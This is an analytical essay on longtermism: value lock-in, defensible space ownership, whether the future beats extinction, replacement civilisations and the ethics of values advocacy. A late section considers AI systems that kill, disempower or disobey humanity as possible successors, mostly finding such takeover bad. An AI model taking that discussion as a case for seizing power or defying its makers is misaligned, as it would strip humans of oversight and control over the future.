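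Concentrated power might be dangerous even if the ruler had no plan to make anything permanent. MacAskill thinks a dictator is unlikely to reflect for years and then give up power. Dictators don't have to justify their moral views and need never hear an opposing argument. The people most likely to win a struggle for world power may also be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic. A world with one ruler also loses the gains that people with different moral views could have made by trading.

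Hanson adds that attempts to avoid a bad lock-in could cause one. In his book, MacAskill favoured a long period of reflection and suggested limits on competition between countries. Hanson replies that any central power able to enforce these could also stop values from changing, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone.

### Owning the stars

Values might become permanent even without a single ruler. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory is much easier than conquering it, so even weak groups can keep what they have. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent in space if star systems are easy enough to defend. Whoever first acquired a star system could then keep it for as long as they liked.

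The initial distribution would therefore greatly influence everything that followed, even though later owners could sell or give away their holdings. A first-come rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the start, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks the initial distribution could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technology, because the energy needed to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies is probably no more than the Sun produces in a few minutes or hours.

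Secure ownership doesn't guarantee stable values, since the owners could change their minds. Distance could also divide a civilisation. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Each colony could carry its own copies of the founding minds, but those copies would have to judge new cases separately. Forethought prefers one central interpreter of the values, partly because separate interpreters might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. Relying on a central interpreter becomes harder as a civilisation spreads.

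It is also unknown whether star systems are easy to defend. This matters most if there are aliens, who might be as powerful as our descendants when the two first meet. If defence is strong, each side could keep its own territory and values, but otherwise the outcome is unknown. Hanson expects that a power ruling Earth's civilisation would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that ruling "forever" is not at issue. Forethought also thinks that first contact is probably billions of years away.

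Hanson is right that this undermines claims that values could stay fixed forever, but a billion years of fixed values would easily count as lock-in under Forethought's definition. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have isolated groups of galaxies from each other. An institution that controlled its whole group would then never meet another outsider.

### How confident Forethought is

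Forethought considers the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. It is less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to their original values. It knows of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that it has identified every possible source of drift. It is especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating.

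Over billions or trillions of years, a society would also have to travel through space and survive physical events that nobody can foresee. Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, which is more than 70 times the present age of the universe. It considers the arguments robust enough to give this a probability of at least 20 per cent. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations. The 20 per cent is the probability that people could build such a society, and is little guide to whether they will.

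### Immortal rulers and designed successors

If rulers stopped dying, their values might last without elaborate institutions to preserve them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime could have lasted indefinitely.

The evidence that death limits regimes is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But according to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. Copying a dictator could remove some of those reasons, but it might also add a new one. Forethought points out that copies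 of a person can come into conflict because each cares about its own happiness, and a thousand copies of Stalin might each want to be in charge.

Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die, but it changes and decays. He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning couldn't change. These are good reasons not to assume that long life locks values in. They are less convincing against Forethought's proposal, because firms change largely as their staff and surroundings do, and software changes mostly because people edit it. An institution that could regularly restore its original staff and control who edited them would be quite unlike any firm so far.

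Rulers who did die could choose successors who shared their values. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems, that designers will be able to choose the preferences of these systems, and that parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictatorship could then last without secret police because a population designed this way would sincerely support it, unlike the population in *The Handmaid's Tale*, much of which secretly hates the regime.

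The same technology could stop moral change in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If parents in 1900 had been able to permanently set their children's opinions about sex and religion, many of the changes of the last century might never have happened, even without a government preventing them.

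### People who edit themselves

People can now change their own beliefs and desires only clumsily, for instance by finding new friends or taking up meditation. MacAskill expects that digital people, and perhaps eventually biological ones, will be able to do it precisely. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of the faith, so that no future evidence could change their mind. A party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable, and other people might be pressured to do the same with the opinions their community considered decent. Some preferences would also last because the people who had them would want to keep them. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to go on wanting it, would have no reason to reverse the change.

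One could object that self-modification would make values less stable by letting them evolve much faster. People like novelty, and many might use the technology to try one outlook after another. Anyone who froze their values might also lose influence to people who could still adapt.

The objection is plausible for the early stages. However, people who experiment with different outlooks can make one permanent at any point, and after that they can't go back to experimenting. If a few people make that choice every year and nobody ever dies, the number with fixed values can only grow. Fixing their values needn't make them less competitive, because they could fix only their ultimate aims and stay flexible about everything else.

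If a billion people each fixed different values, the population's values would be stable but still extremely diverse. The mixture would depend on what people happened to believe when the technology arrived, so this is a clearer case of path-dependence than of everyone's values narrowing to a small set.

### Buying time with time

A ruler could stay in power for a million years without knowing at the start how to do it. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to last 10 years. In that time it finds a way to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process could begin before the technology for permanent control exists. He thinks the American founders may already have achieved this, if the United States goes on to win the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal values into the institutions that follow.

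If the periods keep doubling, the government needs 17 successes in a row to pass a million years. With a 90 per cent chance of success each time, it has about a 17 per cent chance of getting that far. But if the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance is about 81 per cent. So the argument works only if power makes a government steadily safer. Many past governments have become weaker with age, although none of them had AI systems to do their work.

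Forethought gives a related argument that covers stable states of every kind. If there is a constant chance h each year that society enters a stable state, the chance that it has done so after t years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 0.01 per cent, the probability is only about 10 per cent after a thousand years, but it passes 50 per cent after about 7,000 years and 99 per cent after 50,000. Earth could remain habitable for millions of years, so 50,000 years is very short by comparison.

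The result depends on the chance staying constant. If it began at 0.01 per cent and halved every thousand years, the probability of ever entering a stable state would be only about 13 per cent. Forethought replies that if stable states became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised to some extent, because something would be keeping it out of them. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion, because a society that had permanently ruled out tyranny and left everything else open would count as partly stable. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that some features of society will eventually settle than that its values will.

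### Why anyone would want this

Rulers have often tried to make their values last. MacAskill mentions the Albigensian Crusade, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and helped wipe out their religion. He also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and her successor, Elizabeth I, who undid Mary's work by outlawing the Catholic Mass a few years later.

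People with more attractive aims might want stability too. Forethought suggests that libertarians could try to make individual freedom permanent, and that people unsure of their own values might want to protect the conditions in which later generations could work out what is best. A rich society might also be willing to give up some growth for stability if everyone already had all the material goods they wanted.

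Ordinary self-preservation might be a stronger motive. AI systems could think much faster than humans, so centuries' worth of wars and changes of power might happen in a few years. Human leaders who only wanted to survive until old age would have to make society far more stable than it has ever been. Once they had set up the surveillance and treaties to do this, making the arrangement last for another thousand years might take little extra effort. If they expected to live for thousands of years, they would have an even better reason to make it last.

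### When AGI might arrive

Most of these mechanisms depend on AGI, so their timing depends on when it arrives. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He uses these figures only as a rough indicator.

Lock-in could become possible before or after AGI arrives. Forethought thinks the technology for stable institutions could take longer to develop than AGI, but also that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for lock-in.

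MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, and that most of this reduction will come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure. Because the estimate covers the whole century, it depends less on when AGI arrives than on how likely it is to arrive at all and what the people in power then choose to do with it. An earlier arrival would mainly leave less time to influence that choice.

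## Whether the future would be better than none, or than another civilisation's

A civilisation that kept the same values for billions of years could produce an enormous amount of good or bad. Even a future far short of the best feasible one is better than extinction if the good in it outweighs the bad.

One simple way to guess whether the future would be better than none is to imagine the present world copied onto other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz start with this approach in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think the average human life is probably good, because most people say they are content and feel more positive emotions than negative ones. The average life on a factory farm, where about 93 per cent of farmed animals live, is probably bad. Wild animals are harder to judge. Most are small, many die painful deaths soon after birth, and there are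 between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

A lot then depends on how much an insect counts. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, settling space came out good on balance in their model. When they used the square root of that number, it came out bad. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one human counts as much as 860,000 insects with 100,000 neurons each by the first method, and about 930 by the second. They admit that changing other guesses in the model could reverse the answer again. A post-human civilisation might also leave the insects behind, in which case the calculation would not apply to it.

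### What future agents would be trying to do

The case for optimism relies more on motives. People often want good things for their own sake, but seldom bad things. Parents want their children to be happy even if they themselves will never hear about it. Hardly anyone who buys cheap chicken wants the bird to have suffered, and most would gladly have the same meat without the suffering.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that how good a world is depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good. He suspects that altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. Selfish people have little reason to create other happy people, or to make sure new minds can feel joy.

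Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument by comparing future agents' values with those we would hold after careful reflection. The two might be parallel, so that future agents want what we would want; orthogonal, so that they care about things to which we are indifferent; or anti-parallel, so that they want what we would most like to avoid. A paperclip maximiser's values are orthogonal to ours because it is indifferent to happy people and we are indifferent to paperclips.

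They expect a mixture of parallel and orthogonal values, with very little that is anti-parallel. If so, good futures would contain a great deal of deliberate good, while disappointing ones would contain little deliberate bad and might be fairly close to zero in value. In one of their made-up examples, good agents and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering similarly rates the future under good agents at 100 and the future under indifferent agents at −5, for an average of 47.5. Someone who cares far more about suffering rates the same two futures at −10 and −100, for an average of −55.

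Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect so few anti-parallel values partly because the space of possible preferences is vast and the exact opposite of ours would be a tiny part of it. This counting argument has the usual weakness that it leaves out the process that produces the values. Evidence about human beings is more useful. Most people would, other things equal, prefer others to be happy, and human societies ban hurting at least some others but don't ban helping them. If 5 per cent of a population wanted to torment some group and the other 95 per cent objected, the law would probably keep the actual tormentors well below 5 per cent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that the balance of kind and cruel wishes is hard to measure.

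A civilisation could also make the future worse than none without having values exactly opposite to ours. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the punishment deters nobody. They share most of our other values and consider such punishment just. A civilisation that held this belief and could keep prisoners alive for a million years might deliberately create more suffering than any sadist ever has.

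### Suffering as a by-product

Most of the suffering that humans cause today comes from indifference, so deliberate cruelty is a small part of the case against the future. Nobody designed factory farms to hurt animals, for example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard harm from indifference as a serious possibility in the far future too. Powerful agents might create conscious digital minds to use as workers, experimental subjects or game characters. These minds could vastly outnumber their owners, so a small amount of suffering in each could outweigh everything the owners felt.

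It is unclear whether such minds would suffer by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit Carl Shulman with several reasons why evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. An animal pulls away from what hurts it, so pain is usually brief and has to be intense for the animal to learn as much from it as from a long, pleasant meal. One bad injury can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal helps it reproduce nearly as much. An animal that never tired of eating would fail to do anything else. None of these pressures applies to a mind designed from scratch. Its designers could perhaps make its work mildly pleasant and lose little output.

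Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that even a little concern for these minds could do a lot of good. But a little concern has not done a lot of good for farmed animals. In surveys, most people around the world say they care about the welfare of farm animals, though indirect questions suggest that they care less than they say. Meat consumption per person has nonetheless risen for more than half a century. An optimist can answer that farm animals are harder to help, because they evolved to feel pain and treating them decently makes meat more expensive, whereas giving a digital worker a pleasant life might cost almost nothing. Much of the disagreement is about whether suffering would be useful, since competition would then discourage compassion.

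Tomasik doubts that humane values would have enough control to prevent such suffering. He points out that they have only mild control over the world now, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect better institutions for resolving disagreements, partly because a civilisation has to be well coordinated to survive long enough to settle space. But coordination mainly protects those who take part in it. Perfect cooperation among slave owners does nothing for the slaves, and may make the owners better at preventing a revolt.

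Conflict and tyranny add to the danger. In war, the losers usually lose more than the winners gain, even if the winners only wanted land. A sadistic ruler could do more harm with advanced technology than an indifferent one, and some groups might create suffering in order to carry out threats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such acts to use few resources because they leave everyone worse off. This gives rational agents a reason to avoid them, but rational agents have still fought many wars.

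### Whether bad things are easier to produce

The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be somewhat good, but that a world containing only intense pain is terrible. If he is right, bad things are simpler to produce than good ones. Pain alone can make a life dreadful, while a life worth having may need friendship, knowledge, freedom and much else.

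If value is fragile, it is harder to believe that the future will be good on balance. Yudkowsky's bored or unconscious successors would lose nearly all the good in the future, but his argument doesn't imply that they would lose the suffering. If a good life requires five ingredients, a civilisation that supplies only four may create almost no value, while any pain it causes still counts fully against it.

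People who think pleasure alone is enough can avoid this problem, because on their view pleasure is as simple as pain. They can also argue that minds built for bliss might contain far more of it than any human life. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, that only some of this supports conscious experience, and that very little of that experience is close to a peak experience. A designer who aimed only at happiness might get orders of magnitude more of it from the same energy. Someone who wanted to produce suffering could be just as efficient, but suffering that arises as a by-product of other work would be much less concentrated.

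### Working out the balance

Let g be the share of a civilisation's resources that produces good, b the share that produces equally intense bad, and w the weight of bad relative to good. The value of the future is then

V = g − w × b

and it is positive only if w is less than g / b. Suppose 10 per cent of resources produce good, 0.1 per cent produce bad, and the rest do neither. If good and bad have equal weight, the future scores 9.9, counting each per cent of resources as one unit. If bad weighs 50 times as much, the score falls to 5. At 100 times, it is zero, and at any higher weight the future is worse than nothing.

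| Resources that produce good | Resources that produce bad | Weight above which the future is worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 |

Nobody knows either share. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call a wild guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. That ratio would put the threshold at 40 if only deliberate acts mattered, but it leaves out suffering that arises as a by-product.

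Including by-products means dropping the assumption that good and bad are equally intense. Suppose altruists use 1 per cent of resources, and everyone else's activities cause a little suffering as a side effect. If the altruists produce 1,000 times as much happiness per unit of resources as the others produce suffering, the threshold is about 10. If they produce only 10 times as much, it is about 0.1, so the future is bad even by the standards of someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. Christiano's claim about the altruists' 1 per cent therefore holds only if deliberate effort produces far more happiness per unit of resources than other activities produce suffering by accident. That is plausible but untested, since nobody has built either kind of mind.

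The shares in the formula also have to be averages over every possible future. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that 10 per cent of resources produce good and none produce bad, and a 1 per cent chance that a tyrant spends half of everything on torture. On average, 9.9 per cent of resources produce good and 0.5 per cent produce bad, so the threshold is about 20. Someone could therefore be almost certain that the future will contain no suffering and still consistently judge it worse than nothing in expectation.

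### How heavily to weigh suffering

How much weight to give pain relative to joy is a moral question, and people disagree about it enormously. Someone who would accept a minute of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest joy gives pain at most 60 times the weight of joy, minute for minute. Others would refuse that minute of pain for any amount of joy.

Averaging over these opinions is difficult because the result can depend on how we put them on a common scale. Suppose 10 per cent of resources produce good and 0.1 per cent produce bad, and we have 90 per cent confidence that bad weighs the same as good and 10 per cent confidence that it weighs 1,000 times as much. If happiness has the same value on both views, the average weight of bad is 100.9, which makes the future slightly worse than nothing. If instead suffering is equally bad on both views, happiness is worth a thousandth as much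 on the second view as on the first. The average value of each unit of good is then about 0.9, and the future has a positive net value of about 8.9. Neither way of setting the scale is obviously correct.

Some philosophers argue that certain suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. One reason to think so is a result that Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If good and bad simply add up, a world where a billion people live in constant agony is better than one where a billion people have wonderful lives, provided the first world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Giving suffering 1,000 times more weight would only increase the number of barely good lives needed.

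A rule that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering does avoid it, but makes almost any realistic future worse than nothing. The rule also implies that one person's hour of agony could make a galaxy of happy people regrettable, and it requires a line somewhere between pain that happiness can outweigh and slightly worse pain that it can't. Every view about population has some consequence that is hard to accept, so people should probably not be very confident about how much weight to give suffering. Someone who is unsure about that should be correspondingly unsure whether the future would be better than nothing.

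### Suffering that humanity could relieve

Even people who care only about reducing suffering might want humanity to survive. The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans, or whatever succeeds them, could end suffering in nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend this argument to the rest of the universe, which may already contain suffering beings or other things that our descendants would come to care about.

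They offer a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains such things, and that in this case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on improving matters. If altruists have r units of resources for every unit that somebody spends on causing harm, then

suffering relieved per unit caused = 0.20 × 0.25 × r = 0.05r

If r is 40, humanity relieves twice as much suffering as it causes. At 20 the two amounts are equal, and at 10 humanity causes twice as much as it relieves. So the answer depends on the same wild guess as before. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their result an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering for all those altruists to relieve. More seriously, the calculation counts only the new suffering that agents cause on purpose. It leaves out suffering caused as a by-product, which many pessimists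 fear most.

Altruists could also make matters worse by mistake. Many people who love nature would like to see forests and animals on other planets. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity eventually fills a million planets with wildlife. In expectation, that adds another Earth's worth of wild animals, which roughly cancels the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering here.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that people with strongly suffering-focused views disagree about whether preventing extinction is good. Lukas Gloor, who writes on reducing suffering, tentatively thinks that the larger stakes of a surviving civilisation outweigh the benefits of greater stability. Pearce sees little ethical point in even contemplating the destruction of civilisation. A pessimist has strong reasons not to try to cause extinction. The attempt would be monstrous towards everyone alive, would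 discredit concern for suffering, and might leave a brutal, damaged civilisation that later settled space anyway. People who doubt that the future will be good usually conclude that they should try to improve it.

### What the published estimates rest on

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human settlement of space has positive expected value on most welfarist views (those on which only the welfare of conscious beings matters), though not on an overwhelming majority. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues responded with a list of uncertainties and reasons why preventing extinction could be harmful in expectation. Counting moral views gives little guidance, since a minority view might be right.

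MacAskill's estimate compares the future with the best it could be. It rose from below 1 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. According to Forethought, some arguments about moral convergence and compromise first moved him close to 10 per cent, and examining them more deeply then brought him down slightly. The figures summarise his judgement, rather than the output of a model, on questions such as whether a few altruists could trade for most of the galaxies. That they changed tenfold in a few years suggests the evidence constrains them only loosely.

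A very small chance of a terrible future could also cancel out a small positive average. On the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, a 10 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of something near zero give an average of 0.1. If the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, as in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a one in 100,000 chance of it would reduce that average to zero. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a future well enough to rule out a chance of that size.

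Crawford is more sceptical. He thinks we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good, because it depends on a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, that interact in complicated ways. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, and perhaps rough ones too. But people still have to act on some view, and it seems reasonable to think the future is more likely to be good than bad if happiness and suffering count about equally. Expecting a good future becomes steadily less reasonable as suffering is given more weight.

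### If another civilisation took humanity's place

All these estimates compare the future with nothing. But if humanity died out, something else might eventually use the same planets and stars. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth, provided most other mammals survived. They would have hundreds of millions of years to do it before the planet became uninhabitable. Even if no such species appeared, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

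Taking both chances as exactly 50 per cent, the probability that our region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the replacements would be just as good as we would, human extinction therefore loses only a quarter of what it seems to lose. More generally, if a replacement would be worth k times as much as our own future, the share of our future's value that we gain by preventing extinction is

gain = 1 − 0.75k

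| How the replacement compares with a good human future | Gain from preventing extinction, as a share of that future's value |
|---|---|
| Twice as good | −50% |
| A third better | 0 |
| Equally good | 25% |
| Half as good | 62.5% |
| Worth nothing | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good | 175% |

Preventing extinction is still worthwhile for the sake of the far future unless our replacements would be more than a third better than us. The gain is larger if the disaster would kill every living thing on Earth, because only the aliens could then replace us. If they were as good as us, the loss would be half instead of a quarter.

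The probabilities are guesses. Complex animals lived on Earth for over half a billion years before one species built a civilisation, so a second might not appear in the time left, and nobody has yet seen any sign of aliens. If both chances were 10 per cent instead of 50, the region would have an 81 per cent chance of staying empty, and the replacements would hardly affect the calculation. A civilisation that arose later would also reach less of the universe, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest accounting for this by lowering the chance of replacement. Christiano takes the possibility of a successor species seriously enough to have discussed what humanity could leave behind to help a civilisation that arose millions of years later (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*).

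These figures concern only the far future and leave out the deaths of everyone alive, which would be a catastrophe whoever came afterwards. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* also describes recent arguments that humanity's existence has value apart from the welfare of future people. If those arguments are right, another species, however happy, could not replace everything that was lost.

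### Whether the replacements would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that we would like a non-human civilisation less than a human one, because the values we would reach by reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Several readers of their draft disagreed and said they expected the values they would reach by reflection not to depend on anything specifically human.

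An optimist who thinks reflection leads all intelligent beings to the moral truth should expect intelligent raccoons or aliens to find it too, and so regard humanity as fairly replaceable. Someone whose optimism relies on human kindness has more reason to fear extinction. The evidence about human kindness is mixed. People have gradually extended their moral concern beyond the tribe, but they have also invented factory farming and committed genocide. We have no other technological species to compare ourselves with, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that intelligent ants might be better at coordinating than we are.

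Pessimists about humanity's future may still have reason to prefer survival to extinction if another civilisation could replace humanity. Suppose a pessimist thinks a human future would contain 2 units of good and 3 of bad, for a total of −1. If nothing would replace humanity, extinction looks better. But suppose a non-human civilisation would contain the same 5 units altogether, with half as much good relative to bad. That gives 1.25 units of good and 3.75 of bad, for a total of −2.5. With a 75 per cent chance of replacement, extinction has an expected value of about −1.9, which is worse than −1, so even the pessimist should want humanity to survive.

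The argument works only if the replacements would be more than a third worse than humans, which is far from certain. Creatures with very alien values might create less of everything we care about, bad as well as good. If the non-human civilisation contained only 2 units altogether, in the same proportions as before, its total would be −1. Extinction would then have an expected value of −0.75, and the pessimist would still think it slightly better than survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include this possibility in their derivation, but still think pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction.

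### AI systems as successors

An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which would replace humanity's and might use the space that another species or an alien civilisation would otherwise have filled. MacAskill points out that a person who thinks this would be bad for the far future has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. The belief that any civilisation is better than none would give no reason to prevent the takeover.

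Many people believe that settlement by an AI with arbitrary values would be worse than settlement guided by human values, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this is true on nearly all moral views. An AI whose values were unrelated to ours would waste most of the resources it controlled. It might also create huge numbers of digital minds to do its work without caring whether they suffered, which could make the result worse than an empty universe.

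The comparison is less clear for someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have no wish to punish anyone, keep pets or fill planets with wildlife, and it might use machines that feel nothing. An AI that shared our concern for conscious minds but got one important detail wrong could be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to create such minds. So bringing an AI's values slightly closer to ours would not necessarily make the future it creates better by our standards.

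None of this implies that every AI successor would be bad. Running on a computer does not make a system bad, and one that disobeyed its makers might still care about knowledge, friendship and the happiness of others. Christiano, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite on this point, recommends some sympathy for the values that future agents reach through reflection, even where they differ from ours. He thinks we should be willing to give up judgements that are just our quirks, and that there are strategic reasons to cooperate. This is a good defence of successors that have reflected and treat others decently, but a much weaker defence of an AI that seized power to pursue whatever goal its training happened to leave it with.

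The value of an AI civilisation may also depend on whether AI systems can be conscious. If only conscious lives matter, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems can never be conscious, then even an AI civilisation that behaved perfectly would have half the expected value it appeared to have. Human beings could hand over the universe to capable, well-behaved machines that felt nothing, with no conscious being left to notice the mistake. That is a reason to settle the question before choosing such successors, though people who would accept an emulated human mind as conscious can hardly rule out consciousness in other AI systems merely because they run on computers.

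MacAskill also argues that anyone who thinks preventing an AI takeover would improve the far future already believes that events this century can predictably make it better or worse. He sees no strong reason to accept that judgement about AI while refusing to judge whether, say, permanent American dominance would be better or worse than permanent Chinese dominance. One could object that human futures are much more like each other than like anything an AI would build, but he thinks even human futures that are equally easy to imagine today probably differ enormously in value.

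## Whether changing today's ideas can be expected to do good

If events this century can make the far future better or worse, we might improve it by changing the ideas that our successors inherit. People who campaign for the rights of digital minds, write a book on population ethics or run a missionary society are all trying to alter a population's memetic state, which is its stock of ideas, norms and values. We can often observe whether such efforts help or harm people over a few decades, but it is much harder to know whether they would improve a post-human civilisation.

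Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. Preventing extinction is one way to affect that trajectory. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term "trajectory change" for other ways of improving the long-term future. As with MacAskill's persistent path-dependence, the effect must last, matter and not be inevitable, and few reforms meet all three conditions. A campaign that wins a ban on battery cages ten years early spares many hens, but the ban would have come anyway. An odd spelling might last as long as the language but make no moral difference.

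A change in values is a better candidate, because values might lock in. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* points out that if this happens at some stage in our development, improving values beforehand could mean that better ones guide humanity for millions of years.

### The case for spreading values

Tomasik sets out the arithmetic in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, on the website Reducing Suffering. He imagines someone who wants to fill the universe with utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find the idea boring or repellent. Let N be the number of people competing to shape the future, U the number who want utilitronium, and P the chance that humanity survives to settle space. If everyone has an equal say, the share of the best outcome that a supporter can expect is

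P × U / N

A supporter can increase this by raising P or U, and does more good by their own standards with whichever they can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik thinks an organisation that spent millions of dollars on preventing extinction would be lucky to improve the odds by 0.1 per cent. The same money might plausibly increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1, 5 or 10 per cent, because there are so few of them. At 5 per cent, spreading the idea would do 50 times as much good by a supporter's standards as working to prevent extinction.

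The gap exists partly because nearly everyone already wants to avoid extinction, and governments will spend billions to avoid it. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) suggested that this makes work on extinction easier, because it has more allies, but also means that each extra person may add more by working on values, because fewer people do so.

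Tomasik's calculation favours advocacy most for people with rare views. If 50 million people already supported utilitronium, 50,000 converts would raise their number by only 0.1 per cent. The calculation also treats a future without utilitronium as nearly worthless. If an ordinary future is instead worth 0.8 of the best one, and 1 per cent of people want the best one, improving the odds of survival by 0.1 per cent adds about 0.0008 × P. Increasing the number of supporters by 5 per cent adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 × P, or 0.0001 × P, so preventing extinction is eight times better for someone with that view.

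The same arithmetic applies to any goal that few people share. Tomasik says it would work for a Christian who wanted to fill space with tiny minds that regard Jesus as their saviour, and for someone who wanted a great deal of cheesecake. So it can show that advocacy is effective by the advocate's own standards, but it gives nobody else a reason to welcome that advocacy. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because he fears that settling space would create suffering on an astronomical scale.

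More people could accept the case Tobias Baumann makes in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. He mainly wants to spread compassion, including concern for wild animals and digital minds, and thinks it might be enough to convince a small minority. Most people care fairly little about farm animals, yet stunning them before slaughter and passing basic welfare laws prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur. Baumann admits that factory farming is still horrific.

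He adds that advocacy doesn't depend on a detailed forecast. Someone who designs a safeguard for one kind of AI system wastes the effort if a different kind turns out to matter, whereas people who care about all sentient beings can respond to whatever happens. Advocacy still does good only if it increases the number of people who hold the values it promotes, better values lead to better actions, and human values keep some influence over the future. As a possible counterexample to the second condition, Baumann notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which may be full of suffering animals. The third condition would fail if competition or uncontrolled AI entirely determined the future.

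Advocates of a wider moral circle sometimes say they are speeding up an established historical trend. In the discussion of *Future-proof ethics*, a commenter objected that the circle has also narrowed, since many societies no longer give moral standing to ancestors, ghosts or sacred animals. Most modern readers will think those exclusions were right. If so, they are relying on their own judgement about who counts, and the trend adds little to that judgement.

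### Competing for shares of the future

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considered it far-fetched that society's long-term values could be changed, and thought that changing them would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. According to Baumann, one of his reasons is that advocacy is often a contest in which rival groups each spread their own values and their efforts cancel out.

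In a made-up example of the difficulty, two groups of equal size have different values. Each can work on something both want, such as preventing extinction, or try to win over the other's supporters. The numbers measure how much each group gets of what it values.

| | B works for both | B recruits |
|---|---|---|
| A works for both | A 60, B 60 | A 40, B 70 |
| A recruits | A 70, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |

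A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 10 by recruiting, whatever the other does, but if both recruit, each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had if neither did.

*Considerations for growing the pie*, a short post that quotes Christiano, gives reasons to work for the benefit of both sides anyway. People who did not yet know which group they would belong to would choose the world where both cooperate. People who reason alike may also tend to choose alike, in which case deciding to recruit is evidence that one's rivals will do the same. Other people are also more willing to help with a project they believe is good. Finally, an advocate may be mistaken. Someone who has thought about ethics more carefully than 99.9 per cent of people is still only one of about eight million such people, many of whom disagree with them.

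Tomasik originally doubted that the dilemma mattered much. He wrote that even if every effective altruist stopped working on extinction, the chance of extinction would hardly change, because most of the risk is beyond their control and most other people would still care about preventing it. If nine friends with different values copied an advocate's decision, the loss to extinction work would be ten times as large, but spreading values might be 10 or 100 times as effective. In a later note, he said he now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in such dilemmas, and that Christiano's arguments for compromise had proved more persuasive than he first thought. He still defends offering people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about.

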